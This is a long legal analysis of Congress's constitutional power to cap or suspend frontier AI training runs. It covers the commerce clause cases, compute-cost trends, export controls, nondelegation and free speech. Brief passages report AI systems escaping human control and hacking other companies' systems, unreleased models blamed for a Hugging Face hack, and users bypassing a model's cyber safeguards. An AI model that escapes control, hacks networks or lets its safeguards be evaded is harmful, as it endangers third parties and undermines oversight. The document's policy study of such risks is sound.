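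A stronger use of Congress's power over channels would be to forbid companies to sell or send unapproved models across state lines, and then to forbid them to train such models for that purpose. *Darby* upheld the same two steps for goods made by underpaid workers. The ban on training is easy to justify because a finished model is a file that a thief or a careless employee can copy in hours, so a rule that applied only at release would often come too late. Justice Thomas proposed a stricter test in *Raich*, which demands an obvious and direct relation between the means and the regulation of trade. The government would have a respectable case even under that test, because every unapproved model begins with a training run.

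The weakness of the two-step approach is that *Darby* does not cover a model its developer means to keep, because the case concerned goods that the producer intended or expected to ship.

The Research Service paper also discusses taxing and spending. Members have proposed taxing the electricity that data centers use, for example, and withdrawing tax benefits from sites that do not meet environmental criteria. Such measures could make large training runs more expensive but would not suspend them, because a company willing to pay could continue.

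### Chips that crossed a state line

Congress could also tie its limit to the equipment, by forbidding training runs above the threshold on hardware that has moved in interstate or foreign commerce. Companies in Taiwan manufacture most of the leading AI chips, and a chip made in Arizona has usually left the state before it reaches a data center. Prosecutors could therefore meet the commerce requirement in nearly every case by showing where the chips came from, as they do with guns when they charge someone with possessing one near a school.

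A clause limiting the bill to training on chips that have moved in interstate commerce would be useful but weak as the bill's main constitutional basis. Appeals courts accepted similar wording in the amended school gun law, but almost every object contains something from another state. If Congress could regulate every calculation on a chip because the chip once crossed state lines, it could also regulate a mill's flour because the millstone was imported. A Supreme Court that wanted to restore limits on the commerce power might well start by rejecting this theory. Commercial developers would gain little from that, because the government could still rely on the substantial effects test.

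Regulating the sale of the chips is constitutionally safer than regulating their use years later. A sale from a chip company in California to a data center in Texas is interstate commerce in the narrowest sense, and Congress could require, as a condition of the sale, that the buyer respect a limit on training. Such a sale would count as commerce even under the definition in Barnett's history of the word, though Barnett would not accept an outright ban. The export controls in S. 4214 are equally safe because they regulate trade with foreign nations.

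### Training as research

One serious reply from developers would be that training is research rather than commerce. An engineer who begins a run does not know whether it will produce anything worth having, and many runs only test an idea. No buyer can order the model, because it does not exist yet. The same computation in a university would be an experiment, which few people would call commerce. If Congress may suspend research because it could lead to a product, the developers would argue, it may suspend work in any laboratory in the country, and the requirement of economic activity no longer excludes anything a company does.

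The cases since 1942 largely support Congress's power to cap or suspend commercial frontier training, even before a developer has a model to sell. Filburn owed his penalty at threshing, before he had sold or fed any of the excess wheat, and the refrigerant law applies as soon as a factory makes the gas. Courts look at the kind of enterprise and the market it produces for, and an uncertain result does not make the enterprise noncommercial. A mining company that digs an exploratory shaft is in the coal business even if it finds no coal. If a model is a commodity, training it clearly fits the *Raich* definition of economic activity. Developers might argue that a model is not a commodity because they often sell its answers and keep the model itself, but this would not help them much, since the Court has also upheld federal rules for hotels and restaurants, which sell services.

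The warning about laboratories is accurate under current law. Congress probably could suspend commercial research on a dangerous class of drugs. Federal drug law already bars companies from shipping an unapproved medicine across state lines for human trials without clearing the plan with the government. Those who find that alarming have an argument against the modern commerce power as a whole. The original meaning that Berry and Cavedon defend would protect training from Congress, but the narrower rule that Ream's lawyers want would not, because it protects only noncommercial conduct.

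The objection that training is research rather than commerce is therefore weak when a run is meant to produce the next model for sale. The objection gets stronger as the link to a sale weakens, so a model that a company trains only for its own staff is a harder case.

### Safety as the purpose

The bills' supporters say openly that they want to prevent disasters. In a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Casar warned that superintelligence "could risk the security, freedom, and lives of Americans". S. 4214's official title refers to safeguarding the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence". Protecting life and health is the core of the police power, which Congress lacks. Challengers could add that companies produce nearly every dangerous thing in modern life, so if a company's involvement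 turns a safety law into a regulation of commerce, Congress has a police power over everything except private individuals.

*Darby* almost completely answers the objection that a cap's purpose would be safety, because it left the motive for regulating commerce to Congress. The surface mining law that Rehnquist cited with approval in *Lopez* was meant to protect land and water, the drug quotas to prevent addiction, and the refrigerant cap to protect the climate. None of them would survive if a safety purpose were enough to defeat a law. The Court struck down the laws in *Lopez* and *Morrison* because of the kind of conduct Congress was regulating.

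The complaint that the modern commerce power gives Congress a police power over companies still has some force, because Congress can pursue most safety goals through rules for business and no test from the cases prevents it. The power left to the states alone mainly covers the conduct of people outside business.

*McNutt*, the home distilling case now before the Supreme Court, could change this a little. If the justices broadly adopted the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about the police power, developers would argue that suspending training is not a "proper" means either. But the Fifth Circuit was worried about federal control of what people do at home, and regulating a 20-megawatt data center does not raise that worry.

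### Catastrophe and the *Morrison* rule

A better objection is that the harm Congress fears is too remote from interstate commerce. The government would have to argue that a training run may produce a dangerous model, that the model may escape control or fall into the wrong hands, that an attack or accident may follow, and that the economy would then suffer. This chain is longer than the one in *Lopez*, and people dispute every link. Congress had four years of evidence about actual violence when it passed the law that failed in *Morrison*, whereas the disaster that worries Sanders has never happened. An argument from extinction would also leave federal power almost without limit. The end of humanity would end interstate commerce, so Congress could regulate anything with some small chance of causing it, including ordinary biology lessons.

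The government does not need to rely on that chain, and it might well lose if it did. *Morrison* restricts the aggregation of noneconomic activity, especially violent crime, and commercial training is economic. Training affects the markets for AI services, chips and electricity whether or not any model is dangerous, and that effect gives Congress the power to regulate it. Congress may then use that power to prevent a different kind of harm. The government defended the Civil Rights Act this way, with evidence about travel and trade, although Congress plainly wanted to end an injustice.

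Under the commerce doctrine, a law regulating businesses to prevent catastrophe depends on evidence about subscriptions and chip orders, which some people will find unsatisfying. The answer holds as long as the law applies to businesses and the government bases its argument on the market.

The government could also invoke Congress's power to protect the instrumentalities of interstate commerce, even from a purely local threat. This argument is closer to the real concern. The press release from Sanders's office refers to incidents in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. If courts treat the internet as an instrumentality of commerce, a model that breaks into networks threatens it directly, and only two or three steps separate training from harm. The argument would support a limit on models that can break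 into networks better than a limit based on the number of operations, because many large models may never attack anything. The bill's ban on certain "precursor characteristics" is closer to a limit of the first kind. Roll Call lists these characteristics as including the ability to deceive people or to help design weapons, but does not mention hacking.

### Local land and local permits

Another objection to S. 4214 is that it regulates construction. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* notes that state and local governments typically control where data centers are built, although some centers also need federal approvals. Kennedy's concurrence in *Lopez* treated the gun ban's intrusion on education, a traditional state concern, as a reason to strike it down, and zoning is as local as schooling. Davidson (2026), in *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers.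 It’s not that simple*, reports that analysts consider the extent of federal authority over data centers untested. Her article is about electricity, however, and its example is a dispute between states and a federal energy regulator over who is in charge. Such disputes often depend on what Congress has told the regulator to do.

Local control is a weaker reason against federal power when the project is a large commercial plant. The Court upheld the surface mining law, which regulated how coal companies treated and restored private land. State behavior also supports a national rule. According to The Regulatory Review, many municipalities have banned data centers, while several states that want to attract developers have limited their municipalities' power to do so. West Virginia bars its counties and towns from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way". A state that suspended construction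 on its own would mostly send it to states like West Virginia. Balkin designed his theory of the commerce power to address this kind of problem.

Enforcing a cap could also be difficult because, although Congress may override state and local law, the anti-commandeering doctrine bars it from ordering state officials to carry out federal policy. S. 4214 would let the Secretary of Energy enforce compliance partly by "conditioning future permitting". If this refers to federal permits, the provision is lawful but may not affect a site that needs none. If it refers to county building permits, the Secretary could not order the county to refuse them. The bill also sets no fine or prison term, so a developer that kept building might face little more than a subpoena, an inspection and a federal lawsuit. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act avoids this problem by creating its own department and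 punishing violators directly.

### What S. 4214 leaves out

The findings in S. 4214 collect warnings from executives and scientists, followed by their calls for regulation or a pause. Several concern lost jobs, and one mentions a planned data center in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The bill contains no finding that building data centers, or training models in them, affects interstate commerce. The halt also lacks a jurisdictional element. It would apply to every AI data center in the country that met the definition, including one that a university or charity built for its own research.

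These omissions would probably not be enough for a commercial developer to defeat the law. *McClung* held that a law can stand without findings, and jurisdictional elements matter mainly when the activity is not economic. But government lawyers would have to assemble the economic evidence after someone sued, as they did for the first school gun ban. A university could also argue that its own construction has no commercial character. It would probably lose today, because *Raich* does not let judges exempt individual cases from a validly regulated class, but it might win if the Court narrowed *Raich*.

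A redrafted bill could remove most of this risk with provisions that Congress has used before.

1. **Findings about trade.** Congress could find that developers train models for sale in every state, buy chips and power across state lines, and move their projects when one state restricts them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 offers a pattern, since Congress found there that processing and using nuclear material affects interstate and foreign commerce, although it relied on national defense as well. Figures for training alone would make the findings harder to dismiss.

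2. **A rule for release, with training as the means.** The bill could ban the interstate sale or transfer of unapproved models and present the limit on training as a means of enforcing that ban. That would bring the suspension under *Darby* and under Scalia's reasoning in *Raich*.

3. **A severability clause.** The judges in the refrigerant case thought that the ban on production would fall if the rules for allocating allowances fell. A clause directing courts to keep the rest of the law could preserve a limit on commercial developers even if a court exempted universities.

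4. **A jurisdictional element.** S. 2938 already has one. It covers anyone who produces an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and it expressly includes a person who takes steps to start a training run. For the meaning of interstate commerce, it borrows a definition from federal gun law.

The wording of S. 2938 would cover almost every commercial training run, because a developer that sells access over the internet plainly intends its model for interstate use. It is less certain to cover a model meant only for the developer's own engineers. A drafter could let prosecutors prove any one of three things: that the developer trained the model for interstate use, that it ran the training on equipment from another state or country, or that the run was part of a business whose activities affect interstate commerce. The last is the safest basis for regulating an AI company,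 because it relies on the kind of commercial activity that the Court has let Congress regulate since 1937.

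## Unsold models, research runs and cheaper training

A company that trains a model and never sells it is still a business, but its training run is less directly linked to interstate commerce. A university may not plan to sell its model, and a hobbyist may own all the machines used to train one. The further a run is from a sale, the more the government must rely on the aggregation principle or the comprehensive-scheme argument from *Raich*.

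### Models that stay inside the company

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Both companies already have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. One suggestion is for a company to keep its strongest model and give outsiders access only through products for business, science and mathematics.

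The closest parallel to an in-house model is the wheat that Filburn fed to his hens, which reached the market as eggs. An in-house model reaches the market as software, research or a later model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already describes AI systems as increasingly building their own successors. An in-house model can also replace purchases, because a company whose own model writes its code has less need for another developer's service. The company could also start selling access to its model at any time.

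The comparison with Wickard is weaker on lost purchases. Wheat is interchangeable, so a farmer without his own could buy the same thing from a neighbor. If Congress barred a company from training a model stronger than any on the market, the company could not buy an equivalent and would probably keep using an older model of its own. A suspension also doesn't try to support the price of AI, so lost purchases would not defeat its purpose.

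The possibility of a later sale is in one respect a stronger argument for regulating models than for regulating wheat, because a company can use a model for a year and then release it, while wheat fed to hens is gone. The argument is weaker if the company keeps the model in-house because it thinks release would be unsafe, as it may. If Congress also banned the release of unapproved models, no lawful sale could follow, and the government would have to argue, as it did in *Raich*, that the product might get out anyway.

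The government would have better evidence for this than it had about medical cannabis. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But the hack did not put another model on the market, so it supports an argument about protecting the internet better than one about the trade in models.

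The government may hardly need aggregation for the largest runs, whether commercial or in-house. For an in-house run, a court could find a substantial effect on interstate commerce in the company's purchases of chips and electricity and in the products its staff make with the model.

### A university with nothing to sell

Suppose a university trains a model on its own computers to study how such models learn. It charges nobody and plans only to publish a paper. Its non-profit status would not by itself be a defense. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), a dispute over a Maine property tax, the Supreme Court held that a non-profit summer camp could be part of interstate commerce. But that camp charged fees, and most of its campers came from other states.

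Under *Wickard* the university would probably lose, because Congress could reasonably find that research runs, taken together, affect the market. Universities compete with companies for chips, and a university that trains its own models has less need to pay for commercial ones.

*Lopez* gives the university a better argument. Kennedy considered whether the people involved or their conduct had a commercial character, and the majority worried about federal control of schools. The government's stronger reply is that exempting universities would undercut the limit on companies, since Rehnquist left room for rules that are essential to a larger regulation of economic activity. The government could also argue that a run costing millions of dollars is an economic undertaking whatever its purpose, but the same reasoning would cover schools, which buy desks and pay teachers.

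The university's use of the model matters more than its tax status. If it puts the model online for free, people across the country can use it instead of paying a company. One popular free model could displace far more sales than one farmer's wheat did. The university would also have trouble using the rule Ream's lawyers propose, which protects only conduct that is both local and noncommercial, because the downloads would cross state lines. The same problem arises if it rents chips from a cloud company in another state. A university that uses its own machines and keeps the model on campus is in a much stronger position.

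### A hobbyist's own machines

A hobbyist who trains a model at home and doesn't share it resembles Monson with her six plants. Companies sell access to models in a large interstate market, so a court could treat the hobbyist as producing a commodity under the dictionary definition in *Raich*. The Ninth Circuit's decision on homemade machine guns would also help the government.

But Monson's cannabis was interchangeable with a dealer's, whereas a hobbyist's model is currently no substitute for a frontier model. At the speed assumed earlier, one data center chip performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year, so it would need about 800 years to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations. Exempting such a machine would barely weaken a limit on frontier training today. Under *Raich*, the government might win anyway, because Congress could reasonably fear that a developer would split one large run among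 many small machines.

Proposed limits mostly avoid this dispute by setting a high threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, lists sparing small companies, universities and individual researchers as an advantage of such thresholds. The table therefore assumes that Congress has set the threshold low enough to cover every run in it.

| | *Wickard* | *Lopez* | *Raich* | Rule urged in *Ream* |
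|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company model, used only by staff | Within federal power, like feed for animals whose products the farmer sells | Within it, because the company runs a business | Within it | Probably within it, as commercial conduct |
| University model, free to download | Within it, because free copies replace sales | Uncertain | Within it | Probably within it, because the downloads are not local |
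| University model, kept on campus | Probably within it, through the combined effect of such runs | Probably outside, unless a wider limit depends on covering it | Within it, as part of a wider limit | Probably outside |
| Hobbyist's model, kept at home | Probably within it, on the same reasoning | Probably outside, with the same exception | Probably within it, as part of a wider limit | Outside |

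A jurisdictional element covering chips from another state or country might change some of the results in the *Lopez* and *Ream* columns. If the Court adopted the narrower rule, that element would give the government its main argument against the hobbyist, though a weak one.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Small runs matter to a national limit only if they can produce the models that Congress wants to stop. The compute needed to produce those models may fall quickly. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year.

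The researchers used scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place the models on one capability scale. They then fitted the equation *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *C* is a model's capability and *F* is the number of operations used to train it. The slope *k* measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*). Their central values, 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, give a factor of about 6.

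A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would therefore take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ operations after *t* years. The costs below use the same assumed chip speed and $2 hourly rent as before.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | $640,000 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | $110,000 |
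| 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | $18,000 |

By the fifth year, the hobbyist's single chip could finish the run in about twelve months. Hardware is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar increase by a factor of about 1.3 each year, which would reduce the last cost to roughly $5,000.

The later rows are much less reliable than the earlier ones. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from only three families of models, and their results ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a two- to sixfold gain. At a twofold rate, reaching the capability would still take 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations after three years, more than the threshold in Sanders's superintelligence bill.

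The rate may also slow as the runs get smaller. Ho and colleagues assumed it is the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. But Tom Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help large runs much more than small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for the rest. If that pattern continues, a university will benefit from cheaper training long before a hobbyist does.

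### Fixed and falling ceilings

Training with 10²⁶ operations no longer marks the frontier. On December 4, Jared Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year had used less than that. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that some of these models set new performance records. S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, applies only above 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover any of these models.

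In a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold may therefore still cover the strongest models, but it already misses models close to them.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. At the sixfold annual rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about fifteen months of progress. Congress would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover smaller developers.

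The legal basis for the cap would change as training costs fell. At $4 million a run, the government would usually need aggregation, but courts would allow it because most of the developers would still be businesses. At $100,000 or less, the law would also cover university departments and individuals. The government would need *Raich* to apply the law to them, and it could lose that precedent if Ream won on the commerce power.

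Congress could protect small developers by exempting models that cost less than a set amount to train. Pistillo and colleagues describe a California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that would have covered new models only if the computing cost more than $100 million. A cost threshold leaves hobbyists outside the law and makes the law easier to defend as a regulation of business. On the figures above, though, training a model with the capability Congress wanted to limit would cost less than the threshold within a year, and the law would no longer cover it.

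Congress could also write a falling ceiling into the statute, as it did for refrigerants, but the right rate would be hard to choose. If the ceiling fell sixfold a year but the compute needed fell only twofold, after three years the ceiling would be 27 times lower than necessary. It would cover many university runs that posed no threat to the limit, and those universities would have a good argument that Congress had no reason to include them.

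### Small runs and home computers

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett argues that governments will have to lower their thresholds and monitor smaller groups of chips as algorithms improve. Barnett is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the law professor who argued *Raich*. He notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. If a small, exempt developer trained a dangerous model and published it, a limit on every large company would not undo the damage.

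This is a serious argument for covering small runs, but it differs from the reasoning in *Wickard*. Jackson added up many small amounts of wheat, and exempting one farm would have made no difference to the price. With a model that anyone can copy, exempting one run could defeat the law. The government would be arguing that the limit can have no gaps, which is closer to Scalia's reasoning in *Raich* than to aggregation. That argument is also more worrying, because it gives Congress a reason to refuse every exemption, including the kind it once gave to small farms.

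Taken to its limit, this reasoning would justify federal control of any home computer. Kunzelman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits* that lawyers for the home distillers already warn of federal bans on cooking, gardening and remote work at home. Home computers are a more realistic example. Peter Barnett describes a system in which governments move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that would make training more efficient. He adds that internet providers could look for traffic from training runs split among small sites.

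Given how computing works now, Congress can defend a limit on training runs down to the size at which a run could produce a restricted model or form part of a larger run that could. Exempting smaller runs does no harm. Courts could enforce this stopping point by asking for proof. Kennedy wrote in his *Comstock* concurrence that the commerce cases require "a demonstrated link in fact, based on empirical demonstration". Alt and colleagues quote this passage. Under that standard, the government would have to use tests to show what small runs can do. A court applying *Raich*, which requires much less, would probably accept a reasonable prediction.

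This stopping point moves as training gets cheaper, so it will not satisfy anyone who thinks the Constitution should permanently keep Congress out of the home. The rule that Ream's lawyers propose would protect the hobbyist however powerful home computers became. But it would leave the states to regulate private runs under their police power, and one state that declined could leave a gap in regulation that affects the whole country.

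The government's legal argument for regulating home computers would be strongest when such a law was hardest to enforce. Peter Barnett thinks limits based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Federal agents could destroy six plants in a garden, but they could not inspect every computer in the country. Congress has a better chance of controlling the sale of advanced chips while training a dangerous model still takes thousands of them.

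## Limits outside the commerce power

Even a limit on the largest commercial training runs, where the commerce power is strongest, could fail for reasons unrelated to commerce. The president might impose it without a statute, or Congress might give an agency too much discretion. Developers would also argue that it restricts their speech and takes their property.

### Whether a president could act alone

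The Constitution gives the commerce power to Congress, so a president who wants to halt training needs a statute. In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike that he believed would endanger national defense. His lawyers claimed that he had an "inherent power" to prevent a catastrophe. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found authority for the seizure in neither. He added that Congress's power to adopt such a policy was "beyond question". Justice Robert Jackson, whose opinion in *Wickard* had left Congress almost free of judicial control over its use of the commerce power, agreed that the president could not seize the mills without Congress's authorization.

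A president who ordered developers to stop training would therefore look for an existing statute, but the most likely candidates fit poorly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency prohibit the use of property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, but only if the threat comes mainly from abroad. An American company training a model on its own chips in Texas may have foreign shareholders, but the danger would arise within the United States.

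In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that the power to "regulate" imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not include tariffs. By the same reasoning, a president could not use the act to tax training compute, although Congress could impose such a tax within the limits Roberts described in *NFIB*. The ruling matters less to an outright ban, because the act expressly lists "prohibit" among the president's powers.

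The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defense orders ahead of private contracts and allocate scarce materials. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of likely lawsuits against AI rules, Mark and Scher (2025) think the act might allow an order requiring cloud companies to serve vetted customers first. But Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for defense, and Mark and Scher consider it too risky a basis for restricting models.

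### The export-control letter of June 2026

The Trump administration relied on a different statute when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could receive or use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, it could not check users' nationality in real time.

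The government was worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic said the weakness was minor and common to other models. On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was the department's power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep goods and technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That purpose doesn't readily explain why a Canadian would need a license.

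The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of remote software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its statutory authority.

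Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the government's authority plausible. He considers a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, the clearest thing for export law to control. But export law applies only when something is transferred to a foreign country or person. American engineers who train a model in Texas and keep its weights there export nothing. The department could slow them by requiring a license for each foreign colleague who works with the weights, which would hurt companies that depend on foreign researchers. But it could not stop citizens and permanent residents from finishing the training run.

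Government pressure may limit AI developers even where the law does not. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an order Trump signed ten days before the letter, calling for a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The framework was voluntary, but the Center for American Progress argues that the Anthropic episode turned it into licensing in practice. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

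A president could probably obtain a short pause in training the same way, because a company may prefer cooperating to suing. A developer that refused would have a strong case, because no statute authorizes the president to order a suspension. That objection would not apply to a suspension passed by Congress.

### Letting an agency set the ceiling

Because training keeps getting cheaper, Congress may want an agency to lower the cap from time to time. The nondelegation doctrine would require Congress to give the agency an intelligible principle to follow, a test that the Supreme Court applies leniently.

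The latest major challenge, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. The Federal Communications Commission decides how much telecommunications companies must pay into it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld the arrangement, asking whether Congress had made clear "the general policy" and "the boundaries" of the agency's authority. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion did not require Congress to set a numerical limit on the money, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation's Reckoning for Another Day*. But the Court repeated that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decisions will "affect the entire national economy" (quoted by the law firm Rieders Travis).

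A limit on frontier training could well affect the whole economy, so Congress would be safest if it set the first ceiling itself, named the dangerous capabilities it wanted to prevent, and let the agency lower the ceiling only when tests showed that smaller runs could produce them. It could also set a minimum below which the agency could not lower the ceiling. That would give the agency clearer guidance than EPA had for dividing allowances under the refrigerant law, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in 2025.

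The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has a different weakness, because its end depends on a new department's staffing and rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or end it quickly by having the department issue minimal rules. A court might accept this, since Congress often makes a law depend on a later event, but an end date that only Congress could extend would remove the problem.

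### How clearly Congress must speak

The major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used it to reject an EPA plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. An agency that tried to cap training under a general law on energy or consumer safety would very likely lose too. Mark and Scher find no agency with authority to restrict frontier models in general.

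The tariff case left some doubt about how many justices support the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied the doctrine and rejected an exception for emergency statutes. Justices Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. But the three dissenters, Thomas, Alito and Brett Kavanaugh, had joined the 2022 decision, so the split is weak evidence that the Court would relax the doctrine for a domestic rule on AI.

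A statute that names training runs and sets a specific number of operations would easily be clear enough. Congress would need to be equally clear to give the agency any power to lower that number. Mark and Scher think the statute need not list every measure the agency may take, as long as it clearly covers measures of that kind.

Rulemaking would still take time. By their account, White House review of a proposed rule can last 90 days, public comment 60 and review of the final rule another 90. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it would fall more than threefold over those 240 days. Congress could shorten the process by exempting the agency from some of these steps, or avoid the delay altogether by writing a suspension into the statute.

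### Whether training is speech

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court has not decided how it applies to AI models. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights. They rely on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed an export license to publish his encryption program. The Ninth Circuit distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. Nobody can read ideas in billions of weights, so the weights resemble the second kind. But the decision is not binding, and developers would answer that a language model's whole function is to produce text.

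If the First Amendment applies, the government's burden depends on the form of the restriction. A rule that targets particular content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial relation to an important interest. A classic prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance, is the hardest for the government to defend. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the standard was proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

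Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium on protected AI development would come dangerously close to a prior restraint. They prefer a licensing system with clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, in which the government must justify each refusal.

This warning seems too strong for a cap measured in operations. The cap would apply regardless of what the model might later write, and developers could still publish their algorithms and use their existing models. Courts have often upheld rules on what software does, including rules on files for printing guns. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have a good argument that preventing dangerous models is an important interest.

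Developers have a better precedent in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota had taxed the ink and paper used by publications but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large newspapers paid. The Supreme Court struck the tax down. A compute threshold would similarly burden a few large producers of text. But Minnesota had singled out the press, and a general compute cap would also cover models that design proteins or steer robots.

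Congress would lose some of this protection if it defined the forbidden models by what they can say, as the Sanders and Casar bill would do by banning "precursor characteristics" such as deception. Testing for these characteristics means judging a model's output, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. The government could still win, since in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Court let Congress forbid training terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

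Restricting research would be much harder. A cap becomes less effective as better algorithms spread, so Congress might want to keep those algorithms secret, as it did with nuclear weapons research. Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing such secrecy would be a classic prior restraint. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The judge had evidence of what such bombs do, but no comparable evidence exists for a paper on efficient training.

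An order aimed at a single company raises the separate problem of retaliation, which a general cap would avoid. The EFF, a civil liberties group, reports that a court temporarily blocked earlier federal sanctions on Anthropic. The group describes those sanctions as punishment for the company's public refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic spying.

The First Amendment would mainly affect how Congress drafts a suspension, though it might block a ban on publishing research. If a judge halted enforcement during a First Amendment lawsuit, a six-month suspension could expire before it took effect.

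### Closing the gold mines

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Developers forced to leave expensive chips idle would ask for compensation, and the closest precedent is a wartime order that closed gold mines.

By early 1942 the United States was short of copper, mining machinery and skilled miners. On October 8, a month before the Court decided *Wickard*, the War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-208, which classified most gold mines as nonessential. The order, which FindLaw reproduces with the later Supreme Court opinion, gave owners seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty days to stop everything except maintenance. It exempted small mines, such as underground mines that had produced no more than 1,200 tons of ore in 1941. Owners could appeal if the order caused "exceptional and unreasonable hardship". The Board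 hoped the miners would move to copper mines, but few did. The Board revoked the order on June 30, 1945, after almost 33 months.

The Court of Claims, a federal court that heard claims against the government, found the order arbitrary and ruled for six mining companies. The government estimated that it could owe $30 million to $60 million. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Harold Burton reasoned that the government had never occupied or used the mines, that the restriction was temporary, and that the owners' losses were incidental to lawful regulation. Justice John Marshall Harlan, grandson of the justice who wrote the lottery opinion, dissented because he thought the order had the same effect as a physical seizure.

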